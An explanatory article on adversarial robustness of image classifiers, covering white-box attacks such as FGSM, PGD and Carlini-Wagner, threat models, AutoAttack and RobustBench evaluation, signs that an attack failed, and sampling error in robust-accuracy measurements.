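# Adversarial robustness of image classifiers: white-box attacks, defences and the cost in accuracy

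## How a white-box attack on an image classifier works

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture, stored as an array of numbers, and assigns it one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Most current classifiers are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numerical weights learned in training. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the network misclassifies it. The change can be too small for a person to see, and the network may have classified the original picture correctly and with high confidence. Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to classify pictures correctly despite such changes.

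Adversarial examples are older than deep learning. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the earliest known cases to 1988, and by 2004 researchers had shown them for the linear classifiers in spam filters. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, extended the finding to deep image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial examples". For every network and sample they studied, they generated a nearly identical image that the network misclassified. They also compared these changes with random noise on MNIST, a dataset of small grey images of handwritten digits. Noise with a standard deviation of 1, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, made the digits hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%. The direction of a change therefore matters much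 more than its size, and an attacker who knows the network can compute an effective direction.

### Logits, loss and the gradient

CIFAR-10 is a standard dataset for this research. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes 60,000 colour images in ten classes, from airplane to truck, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so an image consists of 3,072 numbers. These are stored as values from 0 to 255, but researchers usually rescale them to run from 0 to 1, so one step on the old scale becomes 1/255 on the new one.

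The network uses these 3,072 numbers to compute ten raw scores, called logits, one for each class. Its answer is the class with the highest logit. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1, by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. People read these numbers as probabilities. The loss measures how wrong the output is, given the correct label. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class.

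A network with three classes might give a picture of a cat logits of 2.0 for cat, 1.0 for dog and 0 for frog. Softmax then gives cat a probability of about 0.67, and the loss is about 0.41. If an attacker alters the picture so that the cat logit falls to 1.4 and the dog logit rises to 1.6, the loss rises to about 0.90 and the network classifies the picture as a dog.

Training uses backpropagation to compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which is how fast the loss would change with a small change in each weight, and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses backpropagation to compute the gradient of the same loss with respect to the pixel values. For a CIFAR-10 image, this gives 3,072 slopes, one for each pixel value. The attacker can increase the loss by slightly raising the values with positive slopes and lowering those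 with negative slopes.

### The threat model

A claim that a classifier is robust needs a threat model, which Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) define in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* as a set of assumptions about the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They point out that without one, the claim is either impossible to falsify or trivially false.

A white-box attacker knows everything about the system: its architecture, its weights and any defence its builders have added. A black-box attacker can at most send in images and see the answers, and grey-box attackers fall somewhere in between. The white-box assumption follows Kerckhoffs' principle, a long-standing rule of cryptography that the design of a security mechanism should not have to stay secret. A defender may still keep a small secret, such as fresh random numbers for each image, if it is easy to replace and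 impossible to extract. A classifier that is robust against white-box attackers is also robust against black-box ones, but the reverse does not hold.

An attack can lower accuracy much more when it is computed on the target network itself than when it is computed on a copy. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) attacked a CIFAR-10 network that they had trained on adversarial examples, a defence called adversarial training. The network scored 87.3% on unaltered images. Its accuracy fell to 50.0% when they computed the attack on the network itself, to 64.2% when they used an independently trained copy, and to 86.0% when they used a copy with ordinary training.

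An attack may be untargeted, where any wrong label counts as success, or targeted, where the attacker wants one particular wrong label. Targeted attacks are harder. Public comparisons of image classifiers mostly use untargeted attacks.

Capabilities usually come down to a norm and a perturbation budget, written ε. The norm is a way of measuring the size of the change, and the budget is the largest size allowed. If δ is the list of changes to the pixel values, then the attacker may use any δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, as long as the result is still a valid image. Two norms dominate:

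- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. With a budget of 8/255, a stored value of 120 may become anything from 112 to 128, and all 3,072 values may move at once.
- The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With a budget of 0.5, the attacker may move one value by half its full range and leave the rest alone, or move every value by about 0.009, which is a little over two steps out of 255.

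A third norm, ℓ0, counts how many pixels have changed, regardless of how much. Budgets under different norms are not interchangeable. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by the full 8/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the usual ℓ2 budget.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, limits changes to CIFAR-10 images to 8/255 in ℓ∞ or 0.5 in ℓ2. These limits come from earlier work, which chose them so that the true label stays the same for every permitted change. A limit can be too large to ensure this. Mądry and colleagues note that an attacker who may shift every value by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, which no classifier could label.

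### Why small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave an explanation that needs only a linear model. Suppose a classifier tells cats from dogs by one score, the sum of all pixel values multiplied by their weights. It answers "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" if it is negative. A change δ moves the score by

w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ.

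Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker raises the score most by moving every value by the full ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative. Reversing these directions lowers the score most. In either case, all the terms shift the score in the same direction, so the total shift is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, or εmn for n values with average absolute weight m.

If every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, the aligned change moves the score of a CIFAR-10 image by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. If the attacker instead chooses the sign of each change at random, most of the terms cancel. The expected shift is then zero, with a standard deviation of √3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.017. The two changes are the same size under either norm, but the aligned shift is about 55 times the standard deviation of the random one. The aligned change would be more than enough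 to get a cat picture with a score of 0.5 misclassified, while a random change would need to produce a shift almost 29 standard deviations from the mean. The gap widens with the size of the image, because the aligned shift grows in proportion to n and the random one only in proportion to √n.

For comparison, an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 permits a shift of at most 0.5 × √3,072 × 0.01, about 0.28, on this same classifier.

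Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on a linear model, a logistic regression that separates handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on ordinary images to 99% on images with each pixel value shifted by 0.25 in the aligned direction.

It is less clear whether the explanation carries over to deep networks, which are not linear, though many consist of a great number of linear pieces. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the strict claim that the network is linear in the region around an input and found it false. Many linear pieces lie between an image and its attacked version, and the attack direction tends to cross more of them than a random direction does. But *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) followed the straight line from an original image to its adversarial counterpart, for 1,000 test images each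 from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and found that the logit of the wrong class changed almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. These findings are compatible because a function made of many short linear pieces can still be nearly straight overall. A gradient attack needs only approximate linearity. Theoretical work on the question continues, including *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), whose title states its result.

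### FGSM: one step

In a deep network there is no single list of weights to align with, so Goodfellow and colleagues used the gradient in its place. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)),

where x is the image, y its correct label, L the loss and ∇ₓL the gradient with respect to the pixel values. The attacker runs the image through the network once, backpropagates once, keeps only the sign of each slope and moves every value by the full budget in that direction. A final clipping keeps all values between 0 and 1. For a targeted attack one uses the loss for the desired wrong label and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

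For logistic regression, FGSM finds the most damaging change that the budget allows. For a deep network it is an approximation, because the slopes may change between the original image and the end of the step. It was still effective against the networks of 2014. With a budget of 0.25 on MNIST, one of them misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

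### PGD: many steps, with a way back

The natural improvement is to take smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each. Alexey Kurakin and colleagues did so in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), and the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) gives their procedure, which clips the pixel values after every step so that none moves too far. Mądry and colleagues put the method into the form that most researchers now use, projected gradient descent (PGD). Its update is

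xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) ),

where α is the step size and Π stands for the projection, which returns the image to the nearest permitted one. Under an ℓ∞ budget an attack runs as follows:

1. Add a random change within the budget to the original image. This is the random start.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image and move each value by α in the direction of its sign.
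3. Project. If a stored value was 120 in the original, the budget is 8 and the step has taken it to 130, set it back to 128. Also keep it between 0 and 255.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
5. Start again from other random points (restarts). The attack succeeds on this image if any of the runs produces a wrong label.

The attack is called projected gradient descent because it descends the negative of the loss, which increases the loss itself. For an ℓ2 budget, the usual version scales the gradient to a fixed length instead of taking its sign, and the projection shrinks the whole change if its length exceeds the budget.

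The step size and the number of steps have to be chosen together, because their product limits how far the attack can move a pixel value. Mądry and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 with steps of 2 and a budget of 8, both on the 0 to 255 scale. Seven such steps can move a value by at most 14, just short of the 16 between the two ends of the permitted range, while twenty steps can cross the range and still leave ample room to change direction. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, used the same ratio of step size to budget on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing. That attack took 20 steps, each a quarter of the budget, with a random start and three restarts, and the worst result was kept for each image. The loss had levelled off before the last step.

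The accuracy that Mądry and colleagues measured on two of their hardened networks shows how much the effort of the attacker matters:

| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | not reported | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | not reported | 45.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 93.2% | not reported |
| PGD, 100 steps | 91.8% | not reported |
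| PGD, 40 steps, 20 restarts | 90.4% | not reported |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 89.3% | not reported |

On CIFAR-10, somebody who had tested with FGSM alone would have overstated the network's robustness by more than ten percentage points.

Restarts can reveal weaknesses that extra steps miss. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports on a CIFAR-10 network that scored 57.4% under the original attack and 57.2% with 100 steps. When Marius Mosbach, an outside evaluator, ran 100 steps with 1,000 restarts, its score dropped to 52.9%. Mosbach used only 1,000 test images, so chance could account for a point or two of the drop, but probably not all of it.

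Mądry and colleagues were more optimistic about the search problem. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images and found many separate peaks in the loss, all nearly the same height. From this they conjectured that no attack that relies only on gradients will do much better than PGD. They acknowledged that isolated higher peaks might exist, and the conjecture does not cover networks whose gradients are useless.

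### The Carlini–Wagner attack: the smallest change that works

FGSM and PGD fix the budget and look for the highest loss within it. Szegedy and colleagues had originally posed the problem the other way round, as a search for the smallest change that produces a given wrong label, and Carlini and Wagner returned to this form. For a target class t, their attack minimises

‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ),

The attack minimises a weighted sum of the size of the change to the image (its squared length in the ℓ2 version) and a term f, where f is the highest logit among the other classes minus the logit of the target class t, or zero if that difference is negative. Once the target class has the highest logit, f is zero and the attack only reduces the size of the change. A variant lets f fall below zero, down to a chosen margin, which produces examples that the network misclassifies with high confidence.

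The constant c sets the balance between causing a misclassification and keeping the change to the image small. If c is too small, the image keeps its correct label, and if it is too large, the attack changes the image more than necessary. Carlini and Wagner use binary search to find the smallest c for which the attack succeeds, running gradient descent in full for each value they try. To keep pixel values valid, they write each as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which lies between 0 and 1 for any w, and search over w. They also start from several random points to reduce the risk of getting stuck in a poor local minimum.

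Using logits rather than probabilities in f turned out to be important. When a network is very confident, its probabilities barely change when the image changes slightly. Carlini and Wagner measured the average gradient of an objective based on cross-entropy, and found it was about one millionth at the original image and about one half at the nearest adversarial example, so no single value of c suits the whole search.

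Carlini and Wagner aimed their attack at defensive distillation, a defence that trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first. This defence had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but the new attack succeeded on 100% of images. The attack is much slower than PGD, so researchers who only want to test whether a network resists perturbations up to a fixed size often use PGD to optimise the same logit-based objective.

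### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly after any change the attacker is allowed to make. An image that the model misclassifies without an attack counts against both, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy.

Nobody can try every permitted change to an image, and Croce and colleagues note that computing exact robust accuracy is NP-hard even for a network with a single layer. Testers instead run attacks and count the images the classifier still labels correctly. An attack may miss a change that would have worked, so the measured number is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and a weak attack gives a number that is too high. A mathematical proof can supply a lower bound, but it is often far below the true value.

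Besides CIFAR-10, researchers often use CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. CIFAR-100 has images of the same size in 100 classes, with 500 training images per class compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10. ImageNet has much larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Inception v3, a well-known ImageNet network, takes an input of 299 by 299 pixels, or 268,203 values, and Carlini and Wagner could make it misclassify images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel value. The usual ℓ∞ budget is 8/255 on CIFAR-100 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

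The last entry on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard is a classifier with no defence, a WideResNet-28-10 trained only on unaltered images. This is a common convolutional network with 28 layers. Its clean accuracy is 94.78%, but its robust accuracy at 8/255 is 0.0% under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks used as the standard test.

### What a small-norm budget leaves out

Small-norm budgets model an attacker who can edit pixel values directly and wants the image to look unchanged. Many real attackers don't fit this description. A printed sticker like the one Tom Brown and colleagues designed, mentioned in the survey *Demystifying Deep Neural Networks Through Interpretation* (2020), can change a small part of the scene as much as the attacker wants. Rotating an image by a few degrees leaves the object recognisable but changes many pixel values by far more than 8/255. NIST also lists printed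 eyeglass frames that mislead face recognition systems, and black and white stickers that make a classifier misclassify road signs.

A tiny pixel change may be lost when the image is printed and photographed. Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial images on an office printer, photographed them with a phone and found that some still fooled the network. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) followed their experiment with ℓ∞ budgets from 2/255 to 16/255, but found that printing destroyed the changes made by plain FGSM and PGD. The attack worked again when it computed its loss from the network's predictions on the printed and photographed images, in many cases reducing accuracy to zero.

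Some attackers do not use gradients. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector, in which researchers picked out 100 adversarial examples from 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers behind these examples had used cropping, masking and blurring.

Carlini and colleagues accept that the small-norm threat model is "highly limited" but defend it for two reasons. It is precise enough for two teams to test the same claim, and a model that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against a realistic attacker with more freedom. The printing experiments suggest a reservation about the second reason, because an attacker who works through a camera has more freedom over the scene but less control over the pixels. Croce and colleagues call small-norm robustness necessary but not sufficient, and a high score at 8/255 is no evidence of resistance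 to stickers.

Such tests are also useful where no attacker exists. If a system fails once in a billion random cases, a million random trials have only about a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, but a search for the worst case may find it quickly. Even the restricted problem of robustness to small perturbations has proved hard. *Position* (2025), a paper mainly about attacks on language models, calls it one of the field's "toy" problems and says that progress on these problems has been slow and often held back by evaluations that lacked rigour.

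## Testing with standard attacks and checking that they worked

The robust accuracy that an attack measures is an upper bound. A first evaluation should bring that bound close to the true value, and it should also check that the attacks did not fail for reasons unrelated to the network's robustness. For a classifier with ordinary gradients and no randomness, a sensible order of work is:

1. Write down the norm and the budget, and measure clean accuracy on the images that the attacks will use.
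2. Run FGSM and PGD on a few hundred images at several budgets, ending with one so large that accuracy has to collapse.
3. Run AutoAttack on the full test set at the stated budget.
4. Check that no change exceeded the budget, that all pixel values still lie between 0 and 1, and how many images each attack broke.
5. Look for signs that an attack failed, repair it and repeat the test.
6. Report the accuracy with the number of images, the attacks and their settings.

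A defence needs a good score at this stage, but that score proves little. Carlini and colleagues consider a test "of very limited utility" if nobody has adapted the attacks to the defence.

### The four attacks in AutoAttack

A PGD test depends on choices that the tester makes, and a poor choice makes the network look better. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many overestimates to a fixed step size, to the cross-entropy loss and to the habit of relying on one kind of attack. They designed AutoAttack so that the tester has nothing to tune. It has four parts:

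- **APGD with the cross-entropy loss.** APGD (Auto-PGD) is a version of PGD that sets its own step size. This part is a single untargeted run of 100 steps.
- **Targeted APGD with the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss.** This part makes nine runs of 100 steps, each aimed at a different wrong class.
- **Targeted FAB.** The fast adaptive boundary attack looks for the smallest change that carries the image across the boundary between the correct class and a target class. It also makes nine runs of 100 steps.
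- **Square Attack.** This black-box attack changes square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that help. It needs the network's output scores but no gradients, and it stops after 5,000 queries.

On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack targets all nine wrong classes. On datasets with more classes, it targets the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image. An image that is still classified correctly after every attack has been through 1,900 white-box steps and 5,000 queries.

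APGD starts with large steps to explore the permitted region and shortens them once they stop paying off. Its first step size is 2ε. With a budget of 8/255 that is 16/255, enough to cross the whole permitted range at once. In a run of 100 steps, the algorithm reviews its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last review raised the loss.
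- The last review left the step size unchanged, and the best loss has not improved since then.

After halving its step size, APGD resumes from the best point found so far. It also uses momentum, so each move combines three quarters of the new step with a quarter of the previous move.

Changing the loss matters more than changing the step size. Across 43 networks trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks, average robust accuracy was 54.84% under the best fixed-step version of PGD with cross-entropy loss. APGD lowered this to 54.00% with the same loss and to 48.53% with the DLR loss.

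Cross-entropy gives almost no gradient when a network is very confident, as Carlini and Wagner had found. Take the three-class example with logits of 2.0 for cat, 1.0 for dog and 0 for frog. Multiplying all the logits by 1,000 changes none of the network's decisions, but the computed probability of cat becomes exactly 1 and the gradient exactly 0. PGD then has no direction to follow. The DLR loss avoids this by dividing one difference of logits by another:

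DLR(x, y) = − (z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i) / (z_π1 − z_π3).

Here z_y is the logit of the correct class, max_{i≠y} z_i is the highest logit among the other classes, and z_π1 and z_π3 are the largest and third-largest logits overall. For the cat picture the loss is −(2.0 − 1.0)/(2.0 − 0) = −0.5, whether or not somebody has multiplied the logits by 1,000. If an attack moves the original logits to 1.4 for cat and 1.6 for dog, the loss becomes 0.2/1.6 = 0.125. A positive value means that the network misclassifies the image. The targeted version, for a target class t, is

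− (z_y − z_t) / (z_π1 − (z_π3 + z_π4)/2),

where z_π4 is the fourth-largest logit.

One CIFAR-10 network in Croce and Hein's collection had this problem of scale. Its clean accuracy was 81.30%. APGD with cross-entropy lowered this only to 79.67%, while targeted APGD with the DLR loss lowered it to 41.16%. PGD with cross-entropy also became far more effective when they divided the network's logits by a constant, which doesn't change the predicted classes.

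### Why the attacks run together

Each of the four attacks can leave a network's accuracy well above what the most successful attack leaves. Croce and Hein measured this gap on 49 networks. The largest gap was 89 percentage points for APGD with cross-entropy, 70 for Square and 59 for FAB. Targeted APGD was the most dependable, with no gap as large as 12 points. Its largest gap was on a network with a defence called k-winners-take-all, which makes the network's output discontinuous. On that network, Square reduced accuracy to 20.44% and targeted APGD to 32.34%, while FAB failed on every image.

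Different attacks can also lower accuracy by similar amounts while breaking different images. AutoAttack therefore counts an image as robust only if the network classifies it correctly before any attack and all four attacks fail on it. To save time, each attack runs only on the images that earlier attacks have not broken. The invented counts below are for 1,000 test images, of which the network classifies 920 correctly without an attack.

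| Attack | Broken if run alone on all 920 | Newly broken in sequence | Still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 185 | 185 | 735 |
| Targeted APGD, DLR | 213 | 31 | 704 |
| Targeted FAB | 208 | 3 | 701 |
| Square | 130 | 1 | 700 |

Robust accuracy is 70.0%. Accuracy under the strongest single attack is 70.7%, and the average across the four attacks is 73.6%. The average has no useful meaning here because an attacker can use whichever attack works on each image.

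AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original publication for 48 of the 49 networks, and the difference was more than 10 points for 13 of them. For the exception, the original evaluation used PGD with 200 steps and 180 restarts and measured 52.81%, while AutoAttack gave 52.84%. Restarts can thus make up for a lack of variety in the attacks, but they take much more computation. Aiming at several wrong classes usually works better than restarting from random points. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, targeted APGD with nine targets beat untargeted APGD with five restarts on 35 of 36 networks, once by more than 12 points. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test and do not regard it as the strongest possible attack.

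### How RobustBench uses AutoAttack

The maintainers of RobustBench run AutoAttack themselves, and they normally require a public paper and the network's weights. They also exclude three kinds of defence, because no standard test of them is reliable, as Croce and colleagues explain:

- **Networks whose gradients are generally zero**, for example because they round the input to a few levels. Gradient attacks cannot start, and attacks without gradients are usually weaker.
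- **Networks with random components.** The same image can receive different labels on different runs, so even the definition of robust accuracy changes.
- **Networks that solve an optimisation problem for each image.** Backpropagating through the loop is very difficult or very expensive.

The absence of such a defence from the leaderboard is therefore no evidence of how strong it is. A developer can run AutoAttack on it independently, but nobody should compare the result with leaderboard scores.

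AutoAttack prints a warning if a network violates these restrictions. It prints another if Square lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the white-box attacks. In the invented example, Square broke one more image in 1,000, or 0.1 points, so no warning would appear. Three more images would have triggered it. The k-winners-take-all network prompted this rule. Its designers had reported 52.4% robust accuracy. AutoAttack's white-box attacks lowered this considerably, and Square then lowered it by more than another 10 points, to 18.50%. When Croce and colleagues ran Square with 30 restarts instead of one, accuracy fell to 7.40%.

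The RobustBench leaderboard lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack and its best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest figure that any valid attack has produced. It ranks models by the second figure, and outside researchers can submit stronger attacks. A network with a neural ODE block, a layer that computes its output by solving a differential equation, scored 71.28% under AutoAttack. Its accuracy fell to 64.20% when the evaluators added adversarial images computed on the network it was built from, which placed it sixteenth instead of fourth.

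The AutoAttack figure can be too high even when an entry has no warning. Two entries that use MeanSparse, an operation added to a network after training, have no warning, but an attack adapted to MeanSparse lowered their accuracies from 75.28% to 73.10% and from 72.08% to 68.94%. Many older entries are marked "Unknown" in the warning column. The best-known column is therefore a better source for figures quoted from the leaderboard.

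### Signs that an attack failed

Some results are impossible, or very unlikely, if the attacks worked. The checklist by Carlini and colleagues includes several of them.

Multi-step PGD can find any perturbation that single-step FGSM can, as well as others, so it should cause at least as many misclassifications. If FGSM causes more, PGD probably has an unsuitable step size or a programming error, or the gradients beyond the first step are misleading.

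A white-box attack should do better than a black-box attack because it can use the network's gradients. If Square or an attack computed on another network breaks images that PGD missed, the likely cause is gradient masking, in which the defence has made the gradients useless without removing the adversarial examples. Attacks should be compared image by image, because two attacks can have the same average success rate but succeed on different images. In Croce and Hein's tests, one network scored 89.48% under APGD with cross-entropy and 35.82% under Square, but targeted APGD showed that its true robust accuracy was zero.

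**Random noise beats a white-box attack.** This points to the same fault. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying at least 10,000 random changes per image.

If accuracy keeps falling as steps are added, the attack has not converged and the measured accuracy is too high. The remedy is to keep doubling the number of steps until accuracy stops falling, and to try other step sizes. The number of steps alone is a poor measure of an attack's strength, because PGD with a badly chosen fixed step size can level off early at a loss well below what APGD reaches.

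Every change allowed under a small perturbation budget is also allowed under a larger one, so accuracy should fall or stay the same as the budget grows. If it rises, the attack is failing to find adversarial examples that exist.

**Accuracy stays above 0% at a very large budget.** With an ℓ∞ budget of 1, the attacker can replace the picture with any other picture, so accuracy should be 0%. A budget of 0.5 already allows the uniform grey square mentioned earlier. The classifier gives that square the same label whatever the original picture was, so it can be right for at most one class. On CIFAR-10, accuracy above 10% at a budget of 0.5 therefore proves that the attack has missed adversarial examples.

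A tester can also check the attack on networks known to be vulnerable. Carlini and colleagues recommend attacking an older defence that others have broken, a deliberately faulty network, and the network being tested, without its defence. If the attack fails on these too, its failure on the new defence is not evidence that the defence works.

The checklist doesn't replace judgement, because some useless defences satisfy all of it and some of the strongest do not. It does help when evaluators investigate odd results. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024), which describes how correcting one line of code broke a defence called Sabre, includes replies from Sabre's authors about items their evaluation had not met. One item was that attacks with many steps should beat attacks with one. They replied that this would hold if the iterative attacks changed images only while the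 network still classified them correctly. But an attack that finds an adversarial example and then moves away from it is faulty, and a competent attacker would keep the example. Sabre's authors also considered gradient-free attacks outside their white-box threat model, although a white-box attacker can run those too.

### Measuring the failure automatically

Thirteen defences that appeared after the checklist still reported accuracies that were too high, as Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) note in *Indicators of Attack Failure*. They replaced the tester's judgement, as far as possible, with six measurements:

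| Failure | When the indicator triggers | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or its computation returns an error | BPDA, which substitutes a smooth function when computing gradients |
| Unstable predictions | At 100 random points within an ℓ2 distance of 0.001, the loss differs from its value at the image by 10% or more on average | EOT, which averages over random choices |
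| Silent success | The attack passes through an adversarial example but returns a later point that is not one | Return the best point found |
| Incomplete optimisation | The best loss so far still moves by at least 1% of its total range in the last 10 steps | More steps or larger ones |
| Transfer failure | The result fools the substitute model on which the attack ran, but not the real defence | Include the whole defence in the attack |
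| Failure without a budget | The attack fails even when it may change the image without limit | A different loss |

The tester first checks a small random sample for unavailable gradients and unstable predictions, because either fault would make a full run pointless. After the attack, the tester checks for silent success, incomplete optimisation and transfer failure. If none of these explains why the attack still fails, the tester runs it on a small sample with no limit on the size of the perturbation.

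Pintor and colleagues found silent success in the PGD implementations of Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks, the four most popular Python libraries for such attacks. Each returned the last point of the run, even if an earlier one had fooled the network. A simple wrapper around the attack can fix this by recording the best point. Transfer failure is harder to fix, because somebody has to work out how to attack the component that was left out. For example, evaluators of one defence that compressed images as JPEG files left out the compression when they computed the attack.

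If no indicator triggers, the tester has ruled out six known faults, but a different attack may still lower the accuracy.

### What loss curves can tell a tester

Plotting the loss against the number of steps can reveal some of these faults. A curve that is still rising at the end indicates that the attack took too few steps, while one that stays at its starting value suggests that the gradient has vanished. A curve that rises and then levels off is a good sign, but the attack may still have reached a poor local maximum, so testers usually check by restarting it from other random points.

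In 2026, Durgule examined whether such curves also indicate how robust a network is. The experiment used three versions of a small convolutional network for Fashion-MNIST, one trained normally and two trained on adversarial examples with ℓ∞ budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. Durgule measured robust accuracy on all 10,000 test images. To analyse the attack's path, Durgule recorded a single 20-step run on each of 3,000 images that the network had classified correctly, tracking the loss, the agreement between successive gradients and the first step at which the network misclassified the image.

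| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.1 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

The two adversarially trained networks had similar loss curves, with average final losses of 0.388 and 0.440, but their robust accuracies at ε = 0.2 differed by almost 60 points. Durgule concludes that loss curves do not reliably show robustness. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the curves come from attacks at ε = 0.1, where the accuracies differ by only 2.3 points and similar curves would be expected. The experiment does show that a loss curve recorded at one value of ε does not reveal a collapse in accuracy at a larger value.

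The gradient measurements are more informative. At the first step, the average cosine similarity between successive gradients was 0.758 for the network trained at ε = 0.1 and 0.198 for the one trained at ε = 0.2, where a value of 1 means that both gradients point in the same direction. The network with the less consistent gradients was slightly more robust at ε = 0.1 and far more robust at ε = 0.2, so how smoothly an attack progresses does not measure how weak a network is. The three networks differed more clearly in the step at which they first made an error. The ordinary network mostly failed immediately, while the one trained at ε = 0.2 classified many images correctly through all 20 steps. These results come from one small architecture on one simple dataset, and such measurements are best used to debug an attack, while robust accuracy is the result to report.

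### Sampling error and the price of shortcuts

A full test is slow. Croce and colleagues needed 11.8 hours on one Tesla V100 graphics processor to run AutoAttack against a WideResNet-28-10 on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Testers save time by using fewer images or weaker attacks, and these shortcuts cause different errors.

With fewer images, the result may be too high or too low by chance. If p is the robust accuracy and n the number of randomly chosen images, the standard error is

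√(p(1 − p)/n).

For a robust accuracy of 70% measured on 1,000 images, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3/1,000) = 0.0145, or about 1.4 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from about 67.2% to 72.8%, so a one-point improvement between two separate samples of this size could easily be chance. The standard error falls to about 0.9 points for 2,500 images and 0.5 points for 10,000. Repeating the attack with new random numbers does not measure this uncertainty, because the images stay the same. Over four repetitions of AutoAttack, robust accuracy had a standard deviation of less than 0.02 points on each of four networks.

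Robust accuracy measured on a small sample can be misleading. In a demonstration on the software page by Croce and colleagues, one network has a robust accuracy of 52% against two of AutoAttack's four parts on 50 images, and 59.53% against all four on the full test set. The stronger test should give the lower figure, but the standard error for 50 images is about 7 points, so sampling error could explain the difference.

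Testing two networks on the same images makes them easier to compare, because only the images on which their results differ affect the comparison. Suppose that, out of 1,000 attacked images, 35 are classified correctly only by network A and 25 only by network B. A's accuracy under attack is then one percentage point higher, with a standard error of about √60/1,000, or 0.8 points. Two separate samples would give a much larger standard error, of roughly 2 points, but even 0.8 is too large to establish that A is better.

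Using weaker attacks can only make the measured robust accuracy too high, and testing on more images does not correct this. The size of the error depends on the network. For one conventional adversarially trained network in Croce and Hein's tests, robust accuracy was 59.54% under targeted APGD alone and 59.53% under the full AutoAttack. For another, the figures were 33.61% and 29.35%. In a separate analysis, Croce and colleagues used only targeted APGD, with three target classes and 20 steps per class, and their results were within 0.5 percentage points of the full test on average.

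*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, June 2026) proposes a new final layer for networks that already have adversarial training. To reduce computation, Wang tested on a fixed 25% of the CIFAR test images, cut the number of steps from 100 to 40 and left out FAB, and estimated that the resulting accuracies were about 0.5 points too high. For the four original CIFAR-10 networks, Wang reports 74.1%, 71.3%, 67.7% and 58.0%, while the leaderboard lists 73.71%, 70.69%, 67.73% and 57.61%. These differences are broadly in line with Wang's estimate, but the standard error for a sample of 2,500 images is larger than 0.5 points, so the effect of the weaker attacks cannot be distinguished from chance.

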